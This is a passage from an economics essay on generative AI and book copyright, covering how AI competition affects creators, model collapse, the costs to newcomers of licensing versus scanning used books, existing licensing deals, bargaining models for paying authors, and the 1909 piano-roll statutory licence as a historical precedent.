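Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began to accept AI images. According to Peukert, the number of images made without AI fell by about 20 per cent, while variety, quality and sales rose across the marketplace. Buyers gained, and the AI images crowded out some of the weaker human creators.

Peukert finds it striking that this figure is so close to those for Unsplash and DeviantArt, but the studies measure responses to different things. The Unsplash photographers were reacting to the use of their own pictures, while Goldberg and Lam's creators were reacting to new rivals. A training fee might have changed the photographers' minds, but it would not have removed the competition in the marketplace.

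Kim, Jin and Lee also found an effect of competition in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), a study of Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly less, and their work got less attention from viewers. Those who drew characters from series flooded with AI images, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Comic artists cut back less, because comics need a consistent style across pictures and image generators were bad at that.

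In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, AI-written novels already sell, including one that earned $643,000. The result for comics may therefore offer novelists little reassurance, even though novels need consistency over hundreds of pages.

Photographers' behavior may not predict novelists' for other reasons too. A photographer who stops uploading to a free site gives up little or no money, while a novelist who withholds her book gives up all its sales. If she publishes it, a developer can buy a copy. Authors therefore have much less scope to hide their work from AI, and the quick reaction on Unsplash probably overstates how much they would withhold in the short run.

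In the long run the reverse could be true. A novel can take years, so an author who depends on the income has to think harder about expected earnings than a hobby photographer does. Peukert cites evidence that when Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Later extensions of already long copyright terms elsewhere seem to have produced almost no additional work. Pay therefore affects how much creators produce, but raising it doesn't always lead to more books.

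### Questions that nobody asks in public

Some of the possible harm falls on readers and programmers who never dealt with an AI firm. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions for free, and anyone can look up the exchanges later. Peukert cites four studies that found a marked drop in activity on such sites after ChatGPT's release.

This comes close to a negative externality in the full sense. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets her answer in private and has no reason to consider the other people who would have found a public answer useful. Public answers could also have been used to train future models. The cause is competition from ChatGPT's output, since programmers would probably have switched to it even if OpenAI had paid for every post it trained on. It is less clear how much knowledge has been lost, because many of the missing questions may have been simple ones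 that the site had already answered.

The evidence on news is more reassuring than Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model implies. An early study that Peukert cites compared the United States, where Google had introduced AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above its search results), with the European Union, where it had not yet done so. The study found that traffic to American news outlets held steady. When ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, visits to news sites rose, although people looked at fewer pages per visit. Peukert considers it too early for strong conclusions, and a stable average could hide losses at small outlets.

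### Sameness and model collapse

AI may also make new work more alike. In experiments that Peukert cites, AI helped some creators produce more novel work, but the average work became less novel. If ten writers ask the same chatbot for a plot, each may write a better story than she would have alone, but readers get ten similar stories. This effect comes from how people use the output, so it would occur even if the developer had licensed all its training data.

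If later models train on this output, the problem could compound. Shumailov and colleagues described the extreme case in 2024 and called it model collapse. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write. A model that has learned this perfectly then writes 1,000 sentences of its own. The chance that the word appears in none of them is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37 per cent

If a model's output never includes a rare word, a second model trained only on that output cannot learn the word. With each round of such training, more rare words, facts and styles disappear, and the output becomes blander.

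In this example, the word cannot disappear if the developer adds the original human sentences to the training data in every round. Books that people wrote before 2023 are therefore a useful reserve, but they lack newer facts and styles. Developers who want recent human writing will have to filter for it, because Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI in more than half of the e-books released in 2025.

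So far, fiction and non-fiction written with AI show no sign of collapse. Readers' ratings suggest that AI books became more appealing between 2023 and 2025. Their gap with human-written books also narrowed when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, which suggests that the models improved, not only that better authors began using them. The number of human-written books has not fallen either.

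### What readers and users gain

Economists measure the benefit to users as consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it for books by comparing the surplus from all e-books released in a year with that from the human-written ones alone. AI books added 0.4 per cent to the surplus in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another.

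This gain is modest for a tripling of releases, and it comes from output, not from training on books in particular. The calculation also takes the human-written books as given, so if competition from AI had stopped some authors from writing, the value of their missing books would have to be subtracted. In the earlier example of a novel that never gets written, the estimate helps measure V, the value that AI substitutes add, but not what readers and authors lose.

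The gains from AI as a whole are far larger. In studies that Peukert cites, it cut the time for professional writing tasks by about 40 per cent and made customer support staff about 15 per cent more productive. Brynjolfsson and Collis estimated in 2025 that consumer surplus from AI in the United States was about $97 billion a year, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue. Such estimates come from offering people different sums to give up a service for a while, and actually paying some of them. Someone who would give up a free chatbot for a month for $30, but no less, gets a surplus of $30 a month from it.

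The $97 billion covers everything people do with AI, including coding and planning holidays, so society does not have to choose between that whole sum and authors' losses, though people sometimes compare the two as if it did. The figure also measures only what AI is worth to its users, and does not subtract the losses of freelance translators and Stack Overflow readers.

It also doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from books. If models trained without books were worth 2 per cent less to users, books would account for about $2 billion of surplus a year, and if they were worth 20 per cent less, about $19 billion. Nobody seems to have measured that percentage, and it can't be worked out from Jia and Nagaraj's test of missing names. Users would lose this surplus only if developers stopped using books altogether. A fee that developers could afford would harm users only to the extent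 that it raised prices or made the models worse.

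## Do the first AI firms to copy books gain a lasting advantage?

A training fee that Google could easily afford might keep a new developer out of the market, leaving users with less choice and probably higher prices. Firms that copied books before anyone charged such a fee would then face less competition. Economists and investors say a firm has a data moat when it has a lasting advantage because rivals cannot get comparable data at comparable cost.

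### The case for a moat

Around 2021, a developer could download millions of books for almost nothing, and no court had ruled on whether training on them required permission. The early firms trained models, sold access to them and spent the revenue on better models. By the time publishers began to sell licences and authors began to win money, these firms could afford to pay, whereas a firm that starts today has to pay before it has earned anything.

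Anthropic's history fits this account fairly well. It downloaded its first pirated books in early 2021 and released Claude in March 2023. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the copying in June 2025, Claude was bringing in more than $1 billion a year. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Investors had valued it at $183 billion, according to an extract from a Washington Post report (Price, 2026, *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*). The settlement was less than 1 per cent of that valuation.

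The gap could also widen because a rich developer can buy exclusive rights to material its rivals want, and a developer with millions of users can learn from how they use its product.

The early firms have a lasting advantage in books only if newcomers must pay far more for books than the early firms did and cannot build a competitive model without them. Both conditions are doubtful.

### What 500,000 books would cost a newcomer

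Suppose a new developer wants 500,000 books that are still in copyright, about as many as the Anthropic settlement covers. That settlement works out at roughly $3,000 a book, according to the blog post *Cut Apart for AI Training* (SmarterArticles, 2026). It paid for past piracy, so the figure is a benchmark rather than a licence price. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports a rate of $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books. The developer could also buy used copies, at an assumed $10 each.

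| Route | Price per book | Cost of 500,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Licences at the settlement rate | $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Licences at the HarperCollins rate | $5,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Used print copies, before scanning | $10 | $5 million |

Scanning adds to the last figure. Published scanning prices start at about ten cents a page, according to SmarterArticles, and cutting off the binding keeps the price near that level. At that price, a 300-page book would cost $30 to scan, so scanning 500,000 books would add $15 million and bring the total to $20 million. That is still one seventy-fifth of the cost of the cheaper set of licences.

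Anthropic's spending suggests that these assumptions are about right. Price reports that the company spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year buying and cutting up millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands. That implies a cost of between a few dollars and $45 a book. The work is also quick. Scanning companies offered to process between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

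Whether a newcomer pays $20 million or $2.5 billion therefore depends mainly on what the law allows. In the Anthropic case, the judge held that scanning purchased books was fair use. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, he reasoned that scanning saved storage space, made the text searchable and put no new copies into circulation. He found no constitutional "right to divide markets", even if authors might have liked to charge more for a digital copy than for a printed one. *Generative AI*, an article on copyright and competition law by Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan, concludes that buying and scanning is a viable path for developers if other courts rule the same way.

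They may not. This was one trial judge's decision, and the case settled before an appeal court reviewed it. If a higher court or Congress required a licence for training, the newcomer would face the larger bill. In the European Union, a publisher can already stop commercial developers from scanning its books for training by opting out.

Under the current ruling, the early copier paid more. Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each pirated book in the settlement, while a firm that gets its books lawfully might pay $40 each. But Anthropic had the pirated books about three years before it began buying print copies in bulk. That head start may have been worth more than the settlement, though a later firm can still get the books.

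Carolan (2026) explains in *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?* that firms do this because it costs less than paying writers. The low cost lets newcomers enter the market, but it also leaves authors without a fee.

### Who is buying used books

Other firms besides Anthropic also buy books in bulk. Reporters hid a tracking device in a rare book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers said they cut up and scan huge shipments of books (404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). The Irish Writers Union told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that technology firms had bought about two million used books, according to Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026). That figure may well be too low, because Anthropic alone bought millions.

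There is less evidence that small firms use this route. An organisation called 2077AI asked a Dutch antiquarian bookseller to quote for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, with delivery to China. It didn't say what the books were for and didn't answer Sataua's questions (*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, 2026). ISBNdb, a book database company, advertised bulk orders of between 1,000 and one million books for training language models. 404 Media reported that, after press coverage, ISBNdb deleted the offer, said it had never bought or scanned a book for AI, and called the pages a "test of market interest". Reporters have clearly identified only two buyers, Anthropic and Amazon, and both are very rich.

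Used copies could also become scarcer. Sellers on the book marketplaces Alibris and Biblio report a sharp rise in bulk orders, according to TechSpot. Although a book's text is non-rival, each paper copy that one developer pulps is unavailable to the next. This hardly matters for common titles. Even at $50 a copy, the newcomer's 500,000 books would cost $40 million including scanning. But early buyers could use up much of the supply of a monograph with a few hundred copies. Anthropic says none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Many self-published novels exist only as e-books, so nobody can buy them second-hand.

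### Whether a newcomer needs the same books

Each extra book improves a model less than the one before. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from the amount of data and computing power behind it. In one widely used version, which DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, the part of the error that more data can remove is:

removable error = c / D^0.28

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data and c is a constant. Doubling the data cuts this error by about 18 per cent, whether the developer starts with one trillion tokens or ten trillion, but doubling from ten trillion takes ten times as much new text.

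If an average book has 130,000 tokens, 500,000 books contain 65 billion. Adding them to ten trillion tokens of other text would cut the removable error by less than 0.2 per cent. The formula treats all text as equally useful, which understates the value of books, since developers want them for their quality. But even if a token from a book were as useful as ten from elsewhere, the cut would be under 2 per cent.

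Some cases differ greatly from that average. Jia and Nagaraj found that training on a particular book makes a model more accurate about that book, especially if the book is obscure. A newcomer could probably build a general chatbot without most of the 500,000 books, but an assistant for engineers would be worse without the engineering textbooks.

A library copied in 2021 also goes out of date, though novels and histories age more slowly. Even the early firms have to keep acquiring new works, and they have no obvious price advantage when they do. Old print books are increasingly attractive because they contain no AI-generated text, a point ISBNdb used in its sales pitch (404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*). Early copiers already have many of these books, but later firms can buy many of them from second-hand shops.

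Early copying may have given AI firms more of a lasting advantage in web text than in books. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that website owners increasingly restrict automated copying. Owners can also take pages down, whereas a publisher cannot recall the books it has sold.

In 2025, Harvard University released nearly a million public-domain volumes that anyone can use for free to train AI. They contain about 240 billion tokens, more than three times as much text as the 500,000 books in the example. Public datasets like this limit what sellers can charge, because developers can use them instead. But they are an imperfect substitute, since US copyright has generally expired only on books published before 1931. A model can learn grammar and storytelling from those books, but not modern medicine or recent slang.

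Developers can also use an existing model to generate training text, which researchers call synthetic data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think this can replace some human data, but not the variety of real material needed for unusual cases and new subjects. Generating synthetic data also takes a lot of computing power, so it helps only newcomers with money.

Distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers, is cheaper. It passes on some of what the stronger model learned from books, without the newcomer having to acquire them. Leading developers usually forbid this in their terms of service, so a firm may object to others copying its model's output even if it copied authors' work without permission.

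A newcomer may not need to train a model from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights, which others can download and adapt. Anyone who starts from such a model benefits from whatever books its developer used to train it. By late 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only some months. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

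A lag of months is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting advantage, but it doesn't prove that early copying gave no advantage, because open-weight developers may have copied books early too. Stout and colleagues recount that authors sued Meta for training its open-weight Llama models on books from pirate libraries, and that the court acknowledged the copying. Settling the question would require a comparison with a developer that never had those books, and nobody seems to have made one at the scale of the leading models.

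Newcomers also depend on other firms continuing to publish weights. Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, but it did not release the weights for Muse Spark when it introduced that model in 2026.

### Exclusive deals and user data

Exclusive licences could shut newcomers out more effectively than the early copying did, but so far they seem to be unusual. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 78 deals for AI training data and found that most of the licences were non-exclusive, so the owner could sell the same material to several developers. Buyers pay extra for exclusivity.

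Suppose, for example, that a publisher's back catalogue is worth $5 million to each of three developers. The publisher could earn up to $15 million by selling to all three, so a developer that wants exclusive rights must offer more than that. The deal makes sense for the developer only if keeping the catalogue from its two rivals protects more than $10 million of its profit. A dominant firm might well pay that much, but a small one would not. An exclusive licence for printed books would achieve little, however, in a country where rivals can lawfully buy and scan used copies.

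Some deals tie the seller to the buyer in other ways. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. As a publisher builds those models into its own systems, switching to another developer becomes more expensive.

User data may create a stronger advantage than books do. Xu and colleagues model a market in which a software company adapts a developer's AI model for its own customers. The company learns how that model behaves and where it fails, which makes adapting the next version cheaper. If adapting an unfamiliar model costs $100,000 and adapting a new version of the familiar one costs $60,000, a rival's model must offer $40,000 more in quality or savings before the company will switch. If half of what the company has learned also applies to the rival's model, the required advantage falls to $20,000.

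In their model, forcing the established developer to disclose everything that would help people adapt its models can backfire. The developer may have been charging a low fee to attract users, expecting to keep them later. If disclosure makes it too easy for users to leave, the developer raises the fee immediately, and software companies may invest less in the technology. The problem can disappear when experience carries over between models. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it shows that an advantage from user data could persist even if every developer had paid for its books.

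Competition authorities have so far focused on control over data in general. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that firms that control key inputs to AI, such as data and computing power, could restrict rivals' access to them. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in a 2023 comment that large firms could entrench themselves by buying exclusive licences to training data. It also said that misusing copyrighted material could count as unfair competition, even where copyright law allows the conduct. Stout and colleagues object that this approach would put competition law in conflict with copyright law and weaken the incentives to innovate that both are meant to protect.

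Bargaining power is a separate concern from any lasting advantage gained by copying books first. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) includes among the relevant rules a 2026 decision by the UK authority on how Google treats publishers in its search service. A news site that relies on Google for visitors is in a weak position to object to Google's other uses of its articles. Self-published authors may have a similar problem with Amazon, which sells most of their e-books and also scans books for AI training.

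### Whether compulsory payment would protect the early firms

Many opponents of compulsory licensing agree that a data advantage that keeps out competitors would be harmful, but they argue that requiring developers to pay for books would create one. If every developer had to license 500,000 books at $5,000 each, only the richest could enter the market. Negotiating with each rights holder would add to the cost. Requiring everyone to license through one collecting society would avoid those negotiations, but Stout and colleagues warn that it could create a monopoly seller.

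The danger is greatest if the duty applies only to future training. Early firms could then keep selling models they had trained without paying, while newcomers paid the full price. Extending the duty to existing models would apply the same rule to every firm, but $2.5 billion is still a smaller burden for a firm with a large income than for one with none.

Supporters of payment reply that the charge could be a share of revenue rather than a fixed sum per book. At 2 per cent, a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would pay $200 million, and a newcomer with $5 million would pay $100,000. A firm with no sales would owe nothing. The early firms would keep their head start, but newcomers would not also face a large entry fee.

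The reply answers the worry about entry costs, provided the law also lets newcomers use the books. If newcomers owed a share of revenue and still had to negotiate with each publisher, a publisher could refuse them or sell only to the highest-bidding developer.

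## Will AI firms pay for books without being made to?

If AI firms paid for books by choice, legislators would not need to set a charge. Some firms do pay, and the best-known price is $5,000 a title. But under the current US ruling a firm can lawfully buy and scan a used copy for about $40, so it needs a good reason to spend more than a hundred times as much on a licence.

### What a licence adds

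One reason to pay is to avoid being sued. Stephens (2026), in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*, argues that taking books looks cheaper than licensing them only until the firm accounts for the risk of a lawsuit. That risk is smaller for a firm that bought its copies. After the Anthropic settlement, Veltman (2026), in *Authors wary of content ownership despite court ruling on Anthropic case*, pointed out that firms may still train on books they purchased legally. A $5,000 licence also costs more than the roughly $3,000 Anthropic is paying for each pirated book, so even a firm that was certain to lose a similar case would save money by skipping the licence, unless it feared a much larger award.

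Court documents accuse Apple of expanding a book-scanning project after calculating that buying and digitising books cost less than licensing e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*. The project, called Project Borders, began in 2025, the year of the Anthropic ruling. Meta's Project Vellum dates from the same year (The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026)).

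A licence can also give an AI firm cleaner files. Software that reads scanned pages makes mistakes, whereas a publisher can supply the finished text with its headings intact. But scanning costs only about $30 a book, so better files probably don't justify a licence price in the thousands of dollars.

Fresh text is harder to get without a licensing deal. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* puts Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit at $60 million a year and OpenAI's deal with News Corp at $250 million over five years. Both sellers produce new material every day, which developers can't buy second-hand. A novel doesn't change after publication, so a developer can get the full text from one used copy.

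Some firms may pay for the sake of their reputation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) observes that licences help developers present their AI as ethical. But investors don't always want firms to take licences. The paper quotes a backer of Suno, an AI music company, who said they probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started out with record-label deals. Suno later settled with Warner Music and took a licence.

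### The deals so far

HarperCollins revealed its deal in November 2024. The deal covers selected older non-fiction titles for three years, and only if the author agrees (Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024)). The buyer is reportedly Microsoft. Authors who accept get half of the $5,000 paid for each book; Alice Robb received the offer for her 2018 book *Why We Dream* (The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*). The author's share isn't counted against the advance, so even an author whose book never earned back its advance receives $2,500.

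Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, had qualms about the equal split but found the price fairly attractive. She also liked the limits on how much text the model may reproduce verbatim. She told Publishers Weekly that HarperCollins regarded the deal as a one-off (*Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal*, 2024). Other authors disliked the whole idea, and the deal became public only because one of them, Daniel Kibblesmith, posted about it and called it "Abominable". The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* noted that nobody outside the deal knew how the parties had set the price.

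A fee like this can lead an author to write a new book only if she expects the money before she starts, and a one-off offer for books already on sale gives her little reason to expect it.

By late 2026, publishers had found several other ways to sell to AI firms. The academic publisher Wiley earned $49 million from AI licences in its 2026 financial year, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), though it is unclear how much reached authors. Google has also agreed with six publishers, including Penguin Random House and Macmillan, to add a feature that lets readers ask questions about e-books they have bought from its store. The Authors Guild welcomed the arrangement.

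Counts of deals depend on what is included. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content licences at about 280 in April 2026. Rob Kelly's tracker, which covers mostly news deals, had reached 99 by September, and Kelly says that training is becoming less common in them (The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026)). Many AI products now look up articles when users ask questions, so their developers have a reason to keep paying for access. Developers have less reason to keep paying for a training licence, because they no longer need the file once the model is trained.

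At a UK publishers' conference in autumn 2026, speakers estimated that licences for AI data of all kinds had brought in $3.2 billion since 2023 (Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026)). Anthropic's settlement is worth nearly half that. The speakers said that news, academic journals, medical literature, reference works, and writing in local languages were in strong demand, but they did not list novels.

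A firm that buys one licence may not accept that it needs others. Microsoft has told a federal court in Manhattan that training on books and news articles is fair use (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). If it wins, it can decline to renew any licence it has bought.

Authors can also license their books to AI developers without a publisher's help, through a start-up called Created by Humans. Fairly Trained certifies models that use copyrighted work only with a licence. Certification shows customers which developers have paid, but it helps authors only if enough customers will pay extra for a certified model. Anthropic's models could not qualify, because the company scanned millions of books without licences.

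### Why two firms may both refuse

Even if AI firms need new books, each may prefer to let a rival pay for them. Suppose two firms each decide whether to pay authors $10 million. Each payment funds new books worth $6 million to each firm, because both can train on them. The table shows one firm's gain or loss, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival pays | Rival doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pays** | 2 | −4 |
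| **Firm doesn't pay** | 6 | 0 |

If both pay, each gets $12 million worth of books for $10 million. But whatever the rival does, a firm is $4 million better off if it doesn't pay. Both therefore refuse and get nothing, when each could have gained $2 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More firms would make the problem worse. With ten, one payment would yield $60 million in benefits across the industry but still leave the payer $4 million out of pocket.

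A firm would pay if doing so brought it more than $4 million of extra benefit, such as cleaner files, grateful customers or a lower risk of being sued. A 50 per cent chance of having to pay $10 million in damages would be enough, since it adds $5 million to the expected cost of refusing. In that case, though, the firm pays because the law might otherwise make it pay more.

Exclusive rights would stop the rival from using the books for free, but the payer would still have spent $10 million on books worth $6 million to it. To break even, it would have to earn another $4 million by winning customers from the rival.

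Two firms that face the same choice every year could also each agree to pay for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the agreement gains $6 million that year instead of $2 million, then gets nothing in later years. Paying is the better choice if the firm values next year's profit at least two-thirds as highly as this year's. But each firm must be able to see whether the other has paid, which is difficult when deals are secret. New books also take years to appear, so a firm may go a long time without noticing any harm from its rival's refusal to pay.

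These figures depend on the fees leading to new books. If each payment sustained books worth only $1 million to each firm, each would lose $8 million if both paid, and refusing would make sense for them. Fagan (2026) therefore treats the question of when the loss of content begins to threaten a model's performance as a practical one. Until then, AI firms have little reason of their own to keep authors writing, even if readers would miss the books.

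A merged firm would have no rival to leave the payment to. It would get $12 million of value from each $10 million payment, so it would gain by paying. But as the only buyer, it could also hold down the price.

### What a dominant buyer pays

Dai and colleagues argue that even if stronger copyright required both firms to pay, and negotiating cost nothing, authors would still get too little. In their model, an AI firm buys content from many authors and combines it to estimate the best answer to a user's question. The more precise the estimate, the more the firm earns. Authors can improve their content by putting in more effort, but each extra unit of effort is harder for them than the last. The firm names a price per unit, and the authors decide how much to supply.

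Suppose each unit of an author's effort adds $100 to the firm's revenue, and *h* units cost her 5*h*² dollars. A little more effort then costs her 10*h* dollars a unit. The best amount for society is ten units, the point at which further effort would cost as much as it adds. If the firm offers a price *p*, she supplies *p*/10 units, and the firm earns:

profit = (100 − *p*) × *p*/10

This is highest at a price of $50, when she supplies only five units. To get a sixth, the firm would have to raise the price to $60 each for all six. That would raise its bill from $250 to $360, which is $110 more for a unit worth $100.

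Dai and colleagues then allow authors' work to overlap. Each author makes her own mistakes, which effort reduces, and also shares an error with other authors, such as a convention or a prejudice. The paper calls an author original if she shares little of this common error. The most original authors put in about half as much effort as would be best for society. In a market with very many authors who all share the error equally, each puts in only about a fifth less than would be best.

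This is because the firm loses more by underpaying authors whose work overlaps. If many similar authors all reduce their effort by a fifth, an extra unit of their work becomes about 60 per cent more valuable to the firm, which stops it from cutting the price further. An original author's work does not become more valuable in this way, because hardly anyone else's work affects what hers adds. She may still earn more per unit than an imitator, but the low price discourages more of her effort, which Dai and colleagues call the "originality penalty".

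This result probably exaggerates the effect on novelists. Authors in the model earn money only from the AI firm and write nothing if it doesn't pay them. Real authors earn most of their money from readers, and the number of human-written books has not fallen so far. Several AI firms also compete for content, which should push prices above what a single buyer would offer. Finally, originality in the model means being closer to the best answer, which fits a medical handbook better than a novel.

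### When authors rely on AI

Dai and colleagues also consider what happens as models improve. Imitators rely on them more heavily, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. The firm cannot tell original work from imitation when it buys, so it offers everyone the same price. Once further imitation is worth nothing to the firm, it will pay no more than the average value of what it buys. If original work is worth $100 a unit and the firm gets nine units of imitation for every original unit, the price cannot exceed $10 a unit. Original authors who can earn more elsewhere stop selling.

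If they all leave, buying more imitation cannot make up for the loss. The variance of the error measures how widely the estimates miss, and precision in the model is one divided by that variance. If the remaining authors share an error with a variance of 1, combining millions of their texts averages out individual mistakes but leaves the shared error, so precision cannot rise above 1. If reliance on AI raises that variance to 2, the limit drops to 0.5.

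Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", because a good model helps create conditions that hold back its successors. Unlike model collapse, it can happen even if people write all the new training data, as long as they rely on AI. The experiments showing that AI assistance made creative work more alike support one step of the argument, but nobody has shown that original authors are leaving for this reason. The outcome also depends on the single price, because a firm that could recognise original work could pay those authors enough to keep them.

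### An intermediary with full information

The proposed solution is an intermediary that bargains for all authors at once. In the example, a price of $100 a unit would get the author to supply ten units, but the firm would have no reason to take part because it would pay out the entire $1,000 it earned from those units. The intermediary therefore combines the price per unit with a fixed sum, known as a two-part tariff.

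The ten units cost the author $500, which leaves a surplus of $500 to share. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the intermediary costs nothing to run, each side gets $250. The author receives $100 a unit minus a fixed $250, or $750 in total. Because the deduction is the same however many units she supplies, she still has the same incentive to supply all ten.

| | Units of effort | Author's gain | Firm's gain |
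|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sets the price | 5 | $125 | $250 |
| The intermediary bargains | 10 | $250 | $250 |

If there were many authors, the intermediary would divide their share of the surplus according to how much each contributed, so original authors would receive more.

To do this, it would have to know what each author's work adds to the model, how much effort she made and what she could earn elsewhere. A real collecting society knows a book's title, its length and perhaps its sales. Every author would have a reason to claim that her work was original, and the society would struggle to check. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that full information is unrealistic and present the design as a benchmark. They leave open whether authors would join voluntarily, and note that authors would probably need an exemption from competition law to bargain together. An intermediary could also serve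 its own interests instead of its members'.

### Whether collective licences can cover most books

Existing collecting societies have the simpler purpose of saving developers from negotiating with every rights holder. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) calls such societies "uniquely equipped" to help authors and publishers earn money from their rights. The Copyright Clearance Center, a US organisation that itself sells licences for AI uses, published the paper. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) also argues for collective licensing. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to make voluntary collective licences easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026).

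Coverage is patchy, however. French societies for music and drama have changed their statutes to include AI, but The Publisher reported in December 2026 that French books still had no collective body to license them for AI use. A large publishing group can negotiate with OpenAI by itself much more easily than a small publisher or a lone author.

Rights holders nevertheless say a licensing market already works. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists deals and collective licences as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". Publishers also argue that a manageable number of licences would cover professionally published work, and that AI firms can afford them.

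Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, is much more doubtful. In a keynote talk, *Generative AI: The Latest Disruptive Technology for Copyright* (2025), she said developers often cannot tell whether the author or the publisher holds the right to license training, because older contracts did not address it. Outside music, the United States largely lacks collecting societies with enough members. She doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center holds the rights it would need for licences on this scale. It also does not have the books' files, which is why developers go directly to publishers. Since nobody knows how much each work contributes to a model, she expects the costs of running a collective scheme would probably exceed what it paid out.

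Whether administrative costs would use up the payments depends on the price per work. Suppose a licensing society collects $10 million for a million works, or $10 each. If finding the owner, checking the contract and sending the money costs $15 a work, nothing is left to pay out. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000, the same $15 is 0.3% of the payment. Samuelson's objection and Sag's argument that collective payment cannot work at the scale of the internet are therefore much stronger for blog posts than for books from established publishers. Anthropic's class settlement also pays enough per book to cover a good deal of searching, but a class settlement can bind owners who never came forward, while a voluntary society can license only its members' works.

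The publishers are right that some books have a market. Wiley has earned licensing revenue, and HarperCollins found both a buyer and willing authors. These deals don't show that a typical novelist could sell a training licence, and buyers' preference for journals and reference works suggests that many could not. ProMarket observes that the feasibility of licensing may influence whether courts consider training fair use, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

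Software might make small deals cheaper to arrange. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents, programs that act for authors and users, negotiate access, credit and payment. If agents cut the cost of clearing the $20 novel in the earlier example from $50 to $1, the two sides would have a gain of $14 to share. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that agents might also fail to coordinate, get into conflicts or collude on prices, so they want legal rules, technical standards and human institutions to supervise the agents. Agents would not give authors any new rights, and a developer could still scan a used copy if that cost less than the negotiated price.

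## How did the law price earlier uses of cultural works?

Player pianos, tape recorders, public libraries and social media each gave people a new way to enjoy creative work without paying its creator for that use. In each case, legislators eventually required someone to pay. For online music and video, companies and rights holders negotiated most of the prices themselves.

### Two cents for a piano roll

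By 1900, many American homes had a player piano, which played tunes from perforated paper rolls. Composers earned money from sheet music but had no right to income from the rolls. John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert told Congress in 1906 that manufacturers were using their work without paying a cent, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). Two years later, the Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers, holding that a roll was not a copy of a song because a copy had to be in notation people could read.

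Congress could have given composers full control over piano rolls, but one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had already signed exclusive long-term contracts with many music publishers in return for taking the test case to the Supreme Court. If composers won control, Aeolian might gain a monopoly. A lawyer for other piano makers said they would agree to pay composers if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms.

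The Copyright Act of 1909 followed that suggestion. Once a copyright owner had allowed one mechanical recording of a song, anyone could make another by paying two cents for each roll or record. This was a statutory licence, meaning permission that the law grants to all users at a set price. Four of the original states had tried something similar in the 1780s for books whose copyright owners did not supply enough copies at a reasonable price.

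The two-cent rate did not change until 1978. US consumer prices rose more than sixfold in that time, so by the end the payment was worth about a third of a cent in 1909 money. Peters (2004), in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, told Congress that the rate also capped what composers could negotiate privately, since no record company would pay three cents for a song it could get for two. Few companies used the licence itself, which required formal notices, and they made private deals instead. Yet composers and publishers defended the licence when the head of the Copyright Office proposed abolishing it in 1961, because they had grown used to it.

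The worry about Aeolian resembles today's worry that a rich AI developer could buy exclusive rights to books. But a price per copy would not work for training. A roll maker sold thousands of copies of a song, while a developer makes a few working copies of a book and sells none. At two cents a copy, the author would earn less than a dollar.

### Germany's levy on tape recorders

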